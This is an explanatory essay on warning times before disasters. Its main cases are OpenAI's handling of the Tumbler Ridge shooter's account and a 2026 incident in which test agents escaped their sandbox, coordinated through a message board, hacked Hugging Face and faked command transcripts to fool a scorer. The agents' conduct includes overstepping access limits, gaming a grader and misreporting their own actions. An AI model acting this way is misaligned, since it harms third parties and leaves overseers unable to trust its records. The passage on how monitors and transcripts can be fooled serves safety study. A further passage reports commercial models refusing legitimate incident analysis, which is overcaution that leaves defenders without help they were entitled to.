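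### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT user in Canada who had described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees debated what to do, and some urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). The leaders declined, and OpenAI only banned the account. On 10 February 2026 the 18-year-old user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a secondary school. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack.

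OpenAI's rule was to refer a user to the police only if there was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had seen no credible or imminent planning. That may well be true, since the attack was about eight months away and the user may not yet have had a plan. But a rule that requires imminence excludes the earliest warnings, which leave the most time to act. Tornado forecasters face the same trade-off between lead time and false alarms.

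Whether there was any recognised warning depends on whose judgement counts. The employees who saw a real danger had about eight months' warning, but they had to persuade their leaders to act. The leaders knew about the case and could have called the police, but they did not think it met the threshold. Under the strict definition, the recognised warning was therefore zero.

OpenAI could not report every violent conversation, because planned attacks are much rarer than suicidal thoughts, and many people write about violence in fiction or ask about it in the news. OpenAI also told the Journal that it weighs the distress that unnecessary police contact can cause individuals and families. These reasons are weaker in this case, which had already passed an automated filter and reached a dozen people, some of whom were alarmed. Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*,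 summarising a later Journal report, says that OpenAI typically referred 15 to 30 cases a year to the police. Ten times as many would still be at most 300 a year. Many would presumably be false alarms, but police could check 300 reports far more easily than nine million.

By comparison, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page records 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026. Those reports are easier to justify because a reviewer can identify an abusive image without predicting what anyone will do.

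It is uncertain whether a call to the police would have prevented the shooting. Officers had already visited the attacker's home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. A report from OpenAI might only have added to an already long police file. It might equally have given officers a reason to return, because they knew about the guns and OpenAI knew about the messages. In the 2003 blackout, FirstEnergy and its neighbour also each held part of the evidence, but the neighbour did telephone FirstEnergy.

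The ban may have made the danger harder to see. After the police released the attacker's name, OpenAI discovered that the attacker had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. A vice president of OpenAI disclosed this in a letter to the Canadian government on 26 February (O'Leary, 2026). She wrote that the company had made its criteria for referring accounts to the police more flexible, because a user may pose a risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025.

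OpenAI had begun revising the criteria with outside experts "several months" before the letter. If it finished the revision before the attack, which is unclear from the letter, rechecking recent bans might have identified this one in time. OpenAI also promised in the letter to give Canadian police a direct contact and to get better at detecting people who return after a ban. Its April policy still refers to "imminent and credible" risk, so the change is in how much evidence reviewers need, and the company still decides whether they have enough.

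OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "grossly insufficient" and has argued for a national threshold for reporting users to the police, according to Fortune (2026). Victims' families filed seven lawsuits that month, and survivors later filed 30 more, according to an article on the website of Edelson, a law firm that also represents the Raines. A federal bill introduced in June would require chatbot companies to have crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide or violence (The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026)). In September, after media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the attacker, Prime Minister Mark Carney said that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn. Karadeglija (2026) wrote in *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*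 that it was not clear whether he meant that bill or another one.

British Columbia's privacy commissioner has ordered OpenAI to produce documents related to the shooting. These could show more precisely what OpenAI's staff understood in June 2025. OpenAI has asked a court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

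## The AI agents that broke out of tests in 2026

In July 2026, during a test of hacking skill, OpenAI's own AI agents got out of their isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was recording the agents' actions and written reasoning as they worked, whereas its leaders could only guess what the Tumbler Ridge attacker would do. About 45 days before the break-in, an OpenAI team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission.

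Most of the dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, which the company published on 26 August with a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). All times are UTC.

### A test that many agents could not pass

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent is given software with a known flaw and has to build a working attack. The agent proves its success by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI uses the test to find out how dangerous its models could be, so it runs the test without the filters that block hacking in its public products. Each agent works alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they could all reach Artifactory, a program on OpenAI's servers that fetched software packages for them.

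The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which were probably impossible. Agents rarely gave up on them. Some agents found that they could leave messages for one another in Artifactory and use flaws in it to reach the internet. Of the tasks they discussed in these messages, 93 percent were among the unsolved 198.

The research organisations METR and Redwood Research studied the agents' behaviour with OpenAI's cooperation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. An internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release, accounted for about 95 percent of the activity. The rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which was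 publicly available.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the automatic scorer to reject a flag obtained by cheating. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers, gained administrator-level access to groups of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The damage to customers was small. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, all apparently connected with hacking tests, according to Hugging Face's forensic timeline, which the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

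### Signals from April to July

The table shows the time from each signal to 04:38 on 11 July, when the agents first obtained secret information from one of Hugging Face's servers.

| Date | Signal | Who noticed at the time | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April or 8 May | An agent writes a stray file to Artifactory | Apparently nobody | 82 or 64 days |
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note asking others for a missing file | Apparently nobody | 59 days |
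| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory | An internal team, at about this time | 45 days |
| 27 June | A security tool detects probing of the research network | On-call staff | 14 days |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents had taken control of Artifactory | Incident responders | 5 days |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | Apparently nobody | 3 days |

The first row has two dates because OpenAI's report is inconsistent. The main text starts with an agent that accidentally wrote a file on 8 May, but the list of events at the end dates the first such file to 20 April. The difference matters little, because most engineers would have seen no significance in a stray file on a package server.

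The internet access on 26 May is the best choice for the first signal. The team saw access that the rules forbade, which was enough to show that a sandbox had failed, even without knowing about Hugging Face. Internet traffic was not always suspicious, because some of OpenAI's training runs were allowed limited web access by another route.

The start of harm could also be dated earlier than 11 July. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated training run found access codes that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online and used them to write to the site. If that counts as harm, it began less than two hours after the first internet access through Artifactory. On 9 July, agents took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud-computing service. Counting that as the start of harm would shorten every figure in the table by two days. Hugging Face's own systems were first compromised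 on 11 July, which was by far the most serious result.

| Interval | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available warning | Internet access, 26 May | Hugging Face compromised, 11 July | 45 days |
| Recognised warning | OpenAI's alert, 19 July | Hugging Face compromised, 11 July | −8 days |
| Detection lag | Hugging Face compromised, 11 July | OpenAI's alert, 19 July | 8 days |
| Response time | OpenAI's alert, 12:03 on 19 July | Staff begin stopping the tests, 17:37 | 5.5 hours |

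The margin is about −8.5 days. The length of the recognised warning depends on whose understanding counts, as it did at Tumbler Ridge. The on-call staff who investigated the 27 June alert knew much of what the agents were doing. If that counts as recognition, OpenAI had 14 days of recognised warning and took 22 days to respond. The table dates recognition to 19 July because the June staff did not conclude that anyone was in danger.

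### Why the tests continued

OpenAI has not explained why the team that noticed the forbidden internet access in May did not get it stopped, saying only that people did not yet understand the wider implications. Models often cheat during training, and most of the cheating is harmless, such as looking up an answer on a public website. People who see such shortcuts every week may have taken this for another harmless one, which would fit Turner's account of misread warnings.

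Leaving the problem alone probably also made it worse. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the order of events from a talk that OpenAI gave in August. On 11 June the company began training the persistent model that later led the attack. That model could use Artifactory and read messages that earlier models had left there. OpenAI later searched the training records and found that agents had probed their surroundings more and more over one of the training runs, and that training had rewarded some of them for it. The incidents of May and June probably helped to teach the model the behaviour it showed in July, whereas the valve failure at Davis-Besse did not make Three Mile Island's valve more likely to stick.

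On 27 June the on-call staff traced the probing to ExploitGym and found that agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. They had done better than most people who received early warnings in other cases, but they then advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. It may be that, because agents in ExploitGym are supposed to hack, the staff could easily mistake signs of hacking for the test working properly.

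Unlike FirstEnergy's operators or Knight's engineers, OpenAI's staff would have lost only some computing time by stopping the test, which they could have run again the next week.

Responders did more after Artifactory failed on the night of 4 July. They found that agents had given themselves administrator control of it, so they took it offline, cancelled the agents' access and blocked the route the agents had used. The next day they told Artifactory's maker, JFrog, about the flaw and put a rebuilt version into service. The rebuild erased the message board as a side effect. The leaders of the response did not know about the board or did not see why it mattered, although on-call staff had linked the agents' activity to a message board eight days earlier.

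OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. By 00:06 on 8 July, agents had found another way onto the internet, and that afternoon they had a new message board running. The responders at OpenAI had fixed the flaw they found, but they had not addressed the real problem, which was that thousands of agents with unsolvable tasks were still looking for other flaws. FirstEnergy's restart of its failed server in 2003 had also left the real problem in place.

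The renewed access on 8 July set off no alarm. OpenAI had software that monitored models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. It used this software on many training runs and on most of its staff's coding agents, but not on these tests. The agents' reasoning was often explicit. One wrote, "We’re attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope." Another refused to take part because the activity was "clearly infrastructure hacking". Like the 97 emails at Knight Capital, these sentences went unread, even though they were clear signs of trouble.

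OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, but in its shorter account that they "should" have.

### Hugging Face's weekend

At 04:35 on Saturday 11 July, an agent uploaded a malicious dataset to Hugging Face, and three minutes later one of the company's servers returned secret information. Agents had been testing exposed user accounts the day before, but Hugging Face would have found it very hard to tell those logins from ordinary ones, so it had about three minutes of usable warning.

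It had much longer to limit the damage. Another eleven and a half hours passed before an agent ran its own commands on a server, at 16:07. The agents then took less than 13 hours to gain administrator-level access across several groups of servers. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the forensic timeline, reports 7,677 recovered actions on that Saturday, more than five a minute. Most of the actions failed, according to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026), but at that rate a few successes were enough.

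Hugging Face has not said exactly when it noticed the agents. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated Thursday 16 July, says it detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which points to Monday 13 July. Its staff cut off the agents' access that day, and the last recorded action came at 14:14. Hugging Face therefore took at most 58 hours to detect them, and probably about two days. According to the forensic timeline, quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside.

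Several of Hugging Face's security tools detected signs of the attack while it was under way. According to noze, nobody connected these signs or raised their priority in time. The company eventually found the intrusion with software that uses language models to sort real threats from everyday noise. It has since arranged for serious alerts to page somebody within minutes on "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

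Hugging Face's investigation was delayed when it tried to use commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 logged events. The models refused much of the work because their safety filters could not distinguish somebody investigating an attack from somebody planning one. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The staff switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which they ran on their own machines, and finished the analysis in hours, though they say it would normally take days.

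### How OpenAI found out

On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed an attack by autonomous AI agents but could not say whose they were. OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, contacted the company on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

The disclosure was another warning sign for OpenAI. It described a swarm of agents apparently built on tools for security research. OpenAI had been running such agents, and eleven days earlier it had found some of them controlling one of its own servers. If OpenAI had searched its logs on 16 July, it might have found the connection three days before the alert. But other companies also test hacking agents, so the connection is easier to see now than it was then.

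The agents had meanwhile been working their way further into OpenAI's own network. On 19 July at 12:03, a monitoring tool reported unusual activity by accounts connected with Artifactory. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. A lot happened in those five and a half hours:

| Time on 19 July | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | Monitoring tool raises the alert |
| 14:43 | Agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool |
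| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of a machine in OpenAI's research cloud |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account |
| 17:34 | An agent solves the hacking task it had been set |
| 17:37 | Staff begin stopping the tests |

Stopping the tests at once would have prevented everything listed after the first row. The 5.5-hour response time is also a minimum, because it only counts the time until staff began to act. They had blocked all new ExploitGym runs by the next day. By 23 July they had reported that the research model and related models were shut down, but on 29 July they found one more copy running.

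OpenAI learned of its part in the Hugging Face attack almost by chance. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them after the break-in. The alert came eight days after the first compromise, and OpenAI took nine days to discover the harm to Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July.

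### Would the new monitoring have raised the alarm in time?

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for training runs and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It estimates that if the current system had been running in July, it would have paged the security team "more than a day" before the agents breached Hugging Face.

A day would have been enough time to respond. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying activity, and expects them to pause the work if they cannot rule out a serious problem within another 30. Even the 5.5 hours taken on 19 July would have left most of a day. If the estimate is right, better detection could have prevented the break-in, as it could have prevented Knight's losses.

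The estimate comes from running a detector on a disaster that its designers had already studied. The tests of VPIN on the flash crash and of frequency data on the 1996 blackout had the same weakness. OpenAI says that for its retrospective reviews it adjusted its monitors to catch more of the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident. It does not say how much the version now in use benefited from this, and it has not published that version's false alarm rate.

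Such a test can show that the agents' writing contained the evidence and that a program could have picked it out. Even that was doubtful for VPIN. But the test can't show how the monitor would handle agents that behave differently, and OpenAI says that future incidents may not resemble this one.

Some rough arithmetic suggests that an attack on this scale should be easy to detect. METR's investigators report that more than 50 agents had joined the message board within a few hours of its first message. Suppose a poor monitor has only a one-in-ten chance of flagging each of them. The chance that it flags at least one is

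1 − 0.9⁵⁰ = 0.995

or 99.5 percent. This assumes that the monitor's mistakes are independent. In practice it might miss all fifty for the same reason, for example because it had never met a message board of this kind.

False alarms would be a problem mainly when no agent is misbehaving. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If a test ran 30,000 and all of them behaved well, a monitor that wrongly flagged 1 percent would produce about 300 false alarms, and staff would soon stop pausing anything. A monitor that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would produce about three, which staff could check within an afternoon.

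The estimate also assumes that people would have acted when paged. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff received an alert and investigated it competently, but they let the test continue. So the new rule requiring staff to pause when in doubt may matter more than the new monitor.

### Agents that falsified their records

METR and Redwood Research found that some of the agents had learned to falsify the records of what they did. A monitor that reads those records can only work if they are true.

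An agent acts by issuing a command and reading the result, and OpenAI stores both in a transcript. The agents expected the ExploitGym scorer to check these transcripts for cheating, so they developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another, and shared it on the message board. Of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that the investigators examined, at least 96, or 7 percent, contained false results. In one, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL" and then paused, but the transcript shows that the command printed a different word and finished at once.

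All the examples they found were small, obvious trials of this kind. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer. The method also had limits, because an agent had to prepare the trick in commands that the transcript recorded correctly, and it couldn't erase what was already there. Some agents edited or deleted log files they could reach, but OpenAI didn't produce the transcripts from those files.

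OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, because the transcripts with false results came from OpenAI. Both could be true in a narrow sense, since a log can accurately record the output of a tool that an agent has tampered with, but that output would still mislead someone reading the log for signs of danger.

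The agents' reasoning was more reliable than the record of their actions. They showed no sign of trying to disguise it, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it too. METR's investigators are not sure why. One possibility they raise is that OpenAI tries not to reward or punish models for what they write in their chains of thought, so the models have had little reason to learn to hide anything there. The undisguised reasoning is encouraging for OpenAI's new monitoring, but the pattern may not hold for later models.

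The investigators were also cautious about their own results because they had relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to read most of the transcripts. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days on site. The investigators caught the model making errors and adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. They could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them, or that they had missed subtler falsification.

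Slow detection makes this problem worse because it gives agents more time to tamper with the evidence. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator access to the servers that stored it. The investigators think it unlikely that agents changed the messages, but the agents had the opportunity because nobody had stopped them earlier. The evidence was safer in older accidents, such as Knight's trading failure and power line failures, because the faulty software or equipment did not alter the exchange's trade records or the frequency charts. Investigators of agent incidents may have to get their dates from systems that the agents never reached. In this case, Hugging Face's own logs provided an independent check on part of the account.

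### Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 hacking tests and found three incidents, which involved six test runs, according to its announcement of 30 July as quoted by Willison (2026). Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that three of the company's models had compromised the systems of three organisations. The earliest incident was in April.

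These agents reached real systems without breaking out, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that had built the tests left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's instructions told Claude, its model, that it was in a simulation without internet access, so Claude treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise. Trying to open a web page from inside the test environment would have exposed the mistake before the first run. Like CrowdStrike's missing check, this would have taken very little work.

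Anthropic's first search missed some transcripts, which the company found in August while collecting material for METR. According to Anthropic's assessment of all four incidents, these transcripts revealed the fourth, which occurred in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic has since searched far more widely. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four incidents came from tests built by the same partner.

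The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also had an incident that year. From 25 to 28 July, its agents, which did have permission to use the internet, took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that one of the models was Claude Mythos 5, running without its usual safeguards against hacking. In a passage of its technical paper quoted by Willison (2026), AISI says that the attempts failed and, as far as it knows, did no real-world harm, which makes this a near miss. Cyber Daily reports that AISI began investigating within an hour of noticing the activity on 28 July. AISI then declared an incident and ended the tests, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm.

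| Case | Event | Discovery | Public disclosure | Event to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11 July | About 13 July by Hugging Face, 20 July by OpenAI | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | About 2 days and 9 days |
| Anthropic, earliest of the first three | April | Late July | 30 July | 3 to 4 months |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | After the other three | 6 to 8 months |
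| AISI | 25 to 28 July | 28 July | 4 August | Up to 3 days |

Anthropic found its incidents because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look, and it found the last one while preparing files for somebody else. No alarm ended either of the long intervals, and without the attack on Hugging Face, the incidents of January and April might still be unknown. Other companies may also have undiscovered incidents in records that nobody has searched.

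Part of the difference between Anthropic and AISI comes from how often their agents misbehaved. AISI's agents did so in 10 of 122 runs, so someone reading 20 of those runs at random would have had an 85 percent chance of finding at least one case. At Anthropic the rate in the first search was six in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, and someone reading 20 runs would have had less than one chance in a thousand of finding a case. Spot checks can therefore work for a small test in which misbehaviour is common, but they are nearly useless for finding rare misbehaviour in a large one, where a program has to check every run.

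AISI may also have been more alert because OpenAI had announced its incident a week earlier. But AISI evidently did not change the test in response. The run started four days after the announcement, with some safety filters off, open internet access and, according to Pinsent Masons, no explicit instructions about what the agents must not do online.

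## What the intervals have in common

The table lists the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI alongside the older cases. A dash marks an interval that nobody has published or that does not apply to that case.

| Case | Latent period | Available warning | Recognised warning | Detection lag | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, 2010 | 9 min, or years | 0 | −4.5 min | About 0 | 5 s |
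| Knight Capital, 2012 | Up to 5 days | 89 min | 0 to −5 min | 0 to 5 min | 40 to 45 min |
| Ohio blackout, 2003 | Up to 8 years | 94 min | 21 min | About 0 | 28 min |
| Iberian blackout, 2025 | — | About 1 min | At most 1 min | About 0 | — |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | 142 days | 0 | 0 to −78 min | Under 78 min | Under 78 min |
| AWS, 2025 | — | 0 | About 0 | About 0 | 2 h 37 min |
| Cloudflare, 2025 | 23 min | 0 | −3 min | 3 min | 2 h 59 min |
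| Microsoft, 2026 | Over 3 months | Up to 15 h | — | — | About 24 h |
| Slammer, 2003 | — | 6 months | — | — | Up to 1 h |
| WannaCry in the NHS, 2017 | — | 59 days | Up to 56 days | Hours | Up to 56 days |
| Facebook in Myanmar, 2017 | — | 5.2 years | 2.3 or 3.8 years | — | 3.3 or 4.8 years |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | — | — | −3 days | 3 days | 2 days |
| Adam Raine, 2025 (alleged) | — | 3 to 4 months | None | — | — |
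| Tumbler Ridge, 2026 | — | 8 months | 0 or 8 months | About 0 | — |
| OpenAI's agents, 2026 | — | 45 days | −8 days | 8 days | 5.5 h |
| Anthropic's agents, 2026 | — | — | −3 to −8 months | 3 to 8 months | — |

For the two worms, the first signal is the patch. The response times for WannaCry and Myanmar are long because they start when someone first understood the danger, well before the harm. Instagram is missing because its harm has no start date.

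Averaging these figures isn't useful because they vary so widely. The mean of the fourteen available warnings, taking the longest figure where there is a range, is about six months, almost 2,800 times the warning the Ohio grid operators had. Without Myanmar the mean is about seven weeks, and the median is about eight hours.

The figures are more alike within each type of incident than across types. The trading failures gave at most an hour and a half of available warning and no recognised warning. The blackouts gave from one minute to an hour and a half. Bad updates and cloud faults, except possibly Microsoft's, gave none, and they took between about an hour and a day to contain. The worms gave two to six months, the chatbot cases three to eight months, and Facebook had years. The only figure for AI agents is 45 days. Two or three cases of each type are too few to show how short or long a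 warning could be.

### Three patterns and their exceptions

Available warning was usually much longer than recognised warning. It can't be shorter, because nobody can recognise a signal before it appears, so only the size of the gap is informative. The gap was large at Knight, in Ohio, at OpenAI and, if the allegations are right, in the Raine case. Thorough investigation also tends to widen the gap. OpenAI searched its own records and found earlier signs of trouble, dating from April or May, but the search could not change when its staff understood what was happening.

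WannaCry is the clearest exception, since NHS Digital knew of the danger for 56 of the 59 available days. Some people also understood the danger early in Myanmar and at Tumbler Ridge. Better detection would have changed little in these three cases because the people who understood the danger could not act on it. NHS Digital had no power to make hospitals install a patch, activists could not remove posts, and OpenAI's worried employees could not call the police without their leaders' approval.

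The last phase of an accident was often too fast for human decisions. In Ohio six main lines tripped in 2.4 seconds, the Iberian grid went from secure to out of step in 79 seconds, and Slammer infections doubled every 8.5 seconds. In all three cases, the harm spread automatically through machines already connected to each other. Knight's losses also mounted automatically, but 45 minutes was long enough for somebody to disconnect the system. Harm came even more slowly where it depended on people, as in Myanmar.

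Agents fall on both sides. OpenAI's agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face, mostly on actions that failed. But in the attack on print servers in August 2026, agents that had already written their exploits broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. An attack by agents may therefore be slow while they look for a way in and very fast once they have one. If so, most of the usable warning comes during the search, when little has gone wrong and stopping the agents seems least urgent.

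The claim that people usually explain precursors away is the weakest of the three. It fits AEP's "fluke" and the OpenAI staff who traced the probing in June and let the test continue. It doesn't fit Knight, where nobody read the emails, or CrowdStrike, which had no precursor. Anthropic also took a precursor seriously when OpenAI's announcement in July led it to search its own records.

### Why these cases overstate failure

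Most of these incidents became well known because the warning failed, so the table cannot show how often warnings fail. Suppose 1,000 serious faults each give a usable warning and people act in time on 900 of them. Investigators will study the other 100 and find a missed warning in every one. They would find the same if people had acted in time on only 100, leaving 900 disasters to study. Only cases where the warning was enough can show that success is possible and what it depended on.

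### The XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is free file-compression software included in many versions of the Linux operating system. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending harmless improvements to the project in October 2021. Other accounts, probably fake, pressed the overworked volunteer who ran it to share control. He did, and on 23 February 2024 Jia Tan added a backdoor that would have let the attacker run commands on affected machines without logging in.

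On 4 March, a testing tool used on Red Hat's versions of Linux began to report errors at the point where the backdoor started. Four days later the attacker, Jia Tan, explained this precursor away with a sham fix, then quietly repaired the backdoor.

Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, had noticed the errors too, and had seen that logging in to his machine took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, describes tracing both problems to XZ Utils and adds that he is not a security researcher. He privately alerted the Linux distributors on 28 March. Debian, one of the largest, withdrew the software the same day, and Freund announced the backdoor publicly the next day.

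| Interval | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent period | Backdoor added, 23 February | Errors appear, 4 March | 10 days |
| Signal to recognition | Errors appear, 4 March | Freund's alert, 28 March | 24 days |
| Recognised warning | Freund's alert, 28 March | Expected wide release | Weeks |
| Response time | Freund's alert, 28 March | Debian withdraws the software | Under a day |

The "weeks" figure comes from Schneier's *XZ Utils Backdoor*, which describes the discovery as pretty much accidental. The warning clearly came before harm, largely because of staged release. Linux distributors put new software into test versions first, a buffer that CrowdStrike's customers lacked. Freund notes that the backdoor had mostly reached only those test versions.

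The case is less encouraging about detection. The attacker made a mistake that slowed each login by half a second, and one curious engineer investigated the delay. Without that mistake, the backdoor might have reached the main versions of Linux unnoticed. Emails pressuring the volunteer were visible on a public mailing list for two years, but impatient users send such emails all the time, so calling them a warning would be hindsight.

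### The year 2000 problem

The other success had a deadline that everybody knew. Programmers in the 1950s and 1960s saved expensive memory by storing only the last two digits of the year. A program that calculated the length of a loan from 1998 to 2005 would subtract 98 from 05 and get −93 years instead of 7. Programmers expected later systems to replace theirs before 2000. But the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* explains that new software had to exchange data with old software, so programmers kept using two-digit years. The repair was easy to put off because it was costly and won managers little credit.

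Specialists had discussed the Y2K problem since the 1980s. The American repair effort began in 1995 and cost about $100 billion, half of the world's total, according to Nextgov's *World spent $200 billion on Y2K fixes, U.S. says* (1999). Counted from the start of that effort, the recognised warning was about five years, and the repairs took nearly all of it. When 2000 began, there were hundreds of reported computer faults but no serious disruption.

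The dispute is over how much harm the work prevented. The Senate committee judged the spending necessary in its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). Quiggin argues in *The Y2K scare* (2004) that most of it was wasted. Countries that had done little, including Italy and much of Eastern Europe, had hardly any trouble. Consultants had predicted that 35 percent of failures would come during 1999 and 55 percent during 2000. Since nobody reported a critical failure in 1999, Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was zero. He thinks most organisations could simply have fixed faults as they appeared.

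Defenders of the effort have a fair answer about the unprepared countries. Software makers distributed their repairs worldwide, so The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* argues that people who had prepared protected those who had not. John Koskinen, who coordinated the American effort, added in an interview with USINFO (2000) that developing countries relied less on digital technology. Quiggin's inference from 1999 is also a little too strong. If 2000 had been due to bring three critical failures, 1999 would have brought about two on average, and the chance of seeing none would still have been about 15 percent. (This assumes that the failures were independent.)

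The committee's own evidence supports Quiggin on the chips built into machinery. In late 1998, experts had projected that 2 to 3 percent of them would fail. By the last quarter of 1999, tests put the rate at 0.001 percent, at least 2,000 times lower. The warning about chips was close to a false alarm, though the one about financial software was sound. Nobody can say exactly how sound, because companies had no reason to report faults they had fixed, and thirty-two countries officially reported no faults even where news services had found some. In *Y2K*, Quiggin complains that almost no peer-reviewed research weighed the costs and benefits.

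This difficulty affects every warning that works, because a prevented disaster looks much like one that was never coming. Successful warnings are missing from the record partly because nobody can prove they worked. The year 2000 problem is also a poor model for most of the cases in the table, since no grid operator or AI company knows when its next accident will happen.

### Larger samples

Security firms and cloud providers keep records of many ordinary incidents, which reduces the bias towards famous ones. Kutscher reports that in Mandiant's investigations for 2025, the median detection lag, or "dwell time", was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage the median was 122 days, and one backdoor stayed hidden for nearly 400. Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise in the overall median to a group of intruders who hide in equipment, such as routers, that security software seldom monitors.

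By this standard, Hugging Face's two days and OpenAI's eight or nine were not unusually slow, though Anthropic's three to eight months are closer to the figures for espionage. It was also ordinary for OpenAI to learn of the harm from Hugging Face, since organisations found the first evidence themselves in only 52 percent of Mandiant's investigations. The true median is probably longer than 14 days, because the figures exclude undiscovered intrusions. Many organisations also delete their logs after 90 days, so the victim of a 400-day intrusion may never be able to date the first two points on the timeline.

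*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared incidents at Microsoft's generative-AI services from June 2020 to February 2024 with incidents at its other services.

| | Generative AI | Other services |
|---|---|---|
| People noticed first, not monitors | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Average time to mitigate (arbitrary units) | 1.12 | 0.65 |

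Microsoft does not allow the times to be published in hours, but incidents in the AI services took about 70 percent longer to bring under control. Part of the difference may be temporary, because nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview. But part of it comes from the product. Among the severe incidents, 14.5 percent involved bad answers from the model. These are much harder to detect with automated monitoring than a server that has stopped responding, and users often reported them.

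*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) reports that automated systems caught about 74 percent of 156 severe incidents at one of Microsoft's AI services between April and June 2025. That is higher than Chen and colleagues' 61.7 percent, though the two studies cover different services and select incidents differently. Only about 28 percent of the incidents needed an urgent software repair. Engineers ended many of the others by rerouting traffic or adding capacity, which can work before anyone understands the cause, as at Cloudflare.

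The false alarm rate of 11 percent is far below the 70 percent for tornado warnings, mainly because server failures are common and easy to detect. The 11 percent rate is therefore no reason to expect a similarly low rate from a monitor that looks for rare misbehaviour by agents.

### Would more capable AI give warning?

In nearly all of the older cases, the fault, such as a sagging power line, did nothing to avoid detection. Jia Tan tried to avoid detection, and more capable AI systems might too. Researchers disagree about how much warning people would then get before losing control of such a system.

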